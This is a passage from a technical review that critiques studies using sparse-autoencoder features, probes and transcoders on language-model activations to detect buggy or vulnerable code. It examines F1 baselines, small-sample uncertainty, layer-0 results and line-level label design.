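Half the functions are buggy, so always answering "buggy" gives an F1 of 0.67. The best HumanEval result is no higher. An F1 of 0.67 on balanced data is compatible with any accuracy from about 51% to 75%, so we can't tell from F1 alone whether the classifier learned anything. Melo and colleagues also report that Gemma's features beat the baselines on accuracy in all three collections.

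The baseline also affects their test of transfer, in which they trained a classifier on one collection, tested it on another and reported the relative change in F1. A detector that always predicts "buggy" scores 0.67 on all three collections, so it would appear to transfer perfectly.

### How much 36 functions can show

The headline score of 0.89 comes from the smallest collection. If the classifier made equal numbers of false positives and false negatives, it got 32 of 36 functions right. The 95% interval for that accuracy is about 75% to 96%. The uncertainty is probably larger than this, because the two versions of each function are not independent examples.

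The choice of layer adds to the problem. The study describes a training set and a test set, but no separate data for choosing among layers and numbers of features. Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 75% at each of Gemma's 26 layers. With 36 functions, the standard deviation of its measured accuracy is:

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 36) ≈ 0.07

The best of 26 independent scores would be about two standard deviations above the average, or 0.89. Scores from neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real inflation would be smaller. Even so, the true accuracy could plausibly be 0.75, which would still be well above chance. The Defects4J result is lower but more reliable, because it comes from five times as many functions.

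The random split may also have separated some pairs, putting one version in the training set and the other in the test set. Melo and colleagues compute Δ over "training code pairs", which suggests that they kept pairs together, though they don't say so. Separating pairs would not necessarily have raised the scores, because the training example most similar to a buggy function would often be its fixed version, so a classifier that memorised examples would tend to give the wrong answer.

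Pairing also means that each project contributes as many fixed functions as buggy ones, so recognising a project or a programmer's style doesn't help predict which functions are buggy. The remaining shortcuts come from the edits. Fixes often add a check, for example, so fixed functions may tend to be longer and contain more `if` statements.

Melo and colleagues included classifiers based on weighted word counts, which cover some of these shortcuts. They also fine-tuned three larger text encoders, but GitBug-Java has only about 144 training functions, too few for such models to perform at their best. They did not compare the SAE features with the raw activations, so their results can't show whether the SAE helped.

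### Success at layer 0

Melo and colleagues found useful features as early as layer 0, and argue that Gemma's early layers already represent the meaning of code in a compact form. But the model has done little or no processing at layer 0, so a simpler explanation is that the classifier used surface cues.

In the GPT-2 SAEs, layer 0 is the input to the model's first layer, so a feature there depends only on the current token and its position. If the activation came from a function's last token, usually a closing brace, it could differ between functions only through their length. If it came from all the tokens, it would reflect which tokens the function contained and where. Neither is enough to determine what a program does. Gemma Scope's layer 0 comes after the model's first layer, so it can include only a little context.

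In one of the paper's examples, a Java function builds a database address and adds a slash even when no database name follows it. The fix moves the slash inside the `if` statement that adds the name. A GPT-2 feature is strongly active where the buggy version joins the pieces of the address, but the fixed version joins pieces too. The feature should be weaker after the fix if it responds to this bug, but about equally active in both versions if it responds to joining strings.

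Melo and colleagues warn that their features may reflect token statistics rather than anything the model computed, citing Heap and colleagues' results on random transformers. They also say that a choice between "buggy" and "fixed" may overstate how well the features match the idea of a bug, and propose testing specific kinds of bug, such as buffer overflows. They do show that a classifier using SAE features can work fairly well on some datasets without any change to the language model.

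### Raw activations and new bugs

A 2026 study of security vulnerabilities supplies the missing comparison with raw activations. In *SAGE* (unrelated to the description-testing agent of the same name), Shan, Qian and colleagues trained their own SAEs on four open models. They compared a linear probe on the activations with a classifier on features from SAEs that had not seen the labels. The results for Llama 3.1 8B are typical:

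| Test set | Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | Probe | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| BigVul | SAE features | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| BigVul | Always "vulnerable" | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| PreciseBugs | Probe | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| PreciseBugs | SAE features | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| PreciseBugs | Always "vulnerable" | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

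On BigVul, the SAE features produce far fewer false alarms than the probe but miss more vulnerabilities. They score higher on F1 and lower on balanced accuracy. The two detectors flag code at very different rates, so a fair comparison would set both to the same recall. BigVul's labels are also noisy, so it is uncertain what either detector learned.

PreciseBugs is harder because its test examples all date from after January 2023, while the training examples are older. The SAE classifier's balanced accuracy on it is barely above chance. Its F1 is 0.35, against a comparison score of 0.04, mostly because it flags more code.

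The full method also trains the SAE on the vulnerability labels, which encourages it to form features for them. This improved the results on BigVul, where about 220 features were enough for 95% of the best performance. But these features can't show what an ordinary SAE would find, because the labels helped create them. Even this method reached a balanced accuracy of only about 0.57 on PreciseBugs.

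### Predicting failure is not finding the bug

"Bug feature" can refer to three different abilities, each with its own test:

| Question | Where to read | Label | Baseline to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the model fail this task? | end of the prompt | failure rate over many attempts | prompt length, difficulty rating |
| Is this finished program wrong? | end of the program | test results | length, difficulty of the task |
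| Which line is wrong? | every line | position of a planted or repaired bug | line number, keywords |

Correctness is easiest to separate from task difficulty when all the programs attempt the same task. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) compares a model's raw activations, without an SAE, on correct and incorrect programs for each task, and derives a direction from the difference. On HumanEval problems, using this direction to choose among several programs written by the model, without running any tests, improved the success rate by 21.3% on average, against 17.7% for the best earlier method. Task difficulty can't explain the gain, because it is the same for every candidate. An SAE feature for correctness should also be able to pick out correct programs among candidates for the same task.

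The third question needs more care, because a detector can score well on individual lines without finding any bug. Take 100 programs of 10 lines each, half of which contain one faulty line. Suppose a detector gives every line of a faulty program a score of 1 and every other line 0. A faulty line then beats all 500 lines from correct programs and ties with the 450 harmless lines in the faulty ones. Its AUROC is:

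(500 + 0.5 × 450) / 950 = 0.76

Its AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance, on lines from faulty programs only. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) avoids this problem by using one model to pick out programs that are probably wrong and a second to rank the lines within them. The paper tests the second model only on incorrect programs.

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an SAE study of individual lines of code. It uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. For each line that the chat-tuned Gemma 2 2B wrote, the method builds a graph of how the active features influenced one another and the next token. A classifier then uses summary statistics of the graph, such as its size and density, to predict whether the line is correct. The classifier's AUROC was 0.80 for Python, 0.72 for C++ and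 0.68 for Java, while measures of the model's confidence stayed below 0.60.

The labels limit what these scores show. GPT-4o assigned them without running tests, and once a line broke the task's requirements, every later line counted as wrong too. In a ten-line program with a mistake on line 4, seven lines would be labelled "incorrect". The classifier therefore learns whether something has already gone wrong, which is more likely towards the end of a program. Later lines also have more text before them and so probably larger graphs. A baseline that uses only the line number would show how much line position affects the scores.

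He et al. also describe a repair. The model wrote a binary search that updated its upper limit with `high = mid`. Searching the list `[5]` for 3 would then loop forever, because `low`, `mid` and `high` all stay at 0. When the researchers set one feature to zero, the model wrote `high = mid - 1` and the function worked. This effect is more specific than Tahimic and Cheng's, since the rest of the program stayed the same, but it is a single example, without a comparison with other features active on that line.

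Methods that use raw activations have gone further in locating bugs. In *Where's the Bug?*, Stein, Wayne and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to find the faulty line using data that did not mark which lines were faulty. Across Defects4J and seven other datasets, the probe's first choice was right on average 34.6% more often than the best competing method's, and 93.4% more often than the answer GPT-4o gave when asked directly.

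For security flaws, *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compares each token's activation with a direction for secure code. In its Python example, the secure function has the highest values and the insecure function has strongly negative ones. A keyword reveals some flaws, such as C's unsafe `gets` in place of `fgets`, so a good test would include flaws where the same tokens are safe in one program and unsafe in another. The Java function with the misplaced slash is a natural example because its fix mostly moves existing code.
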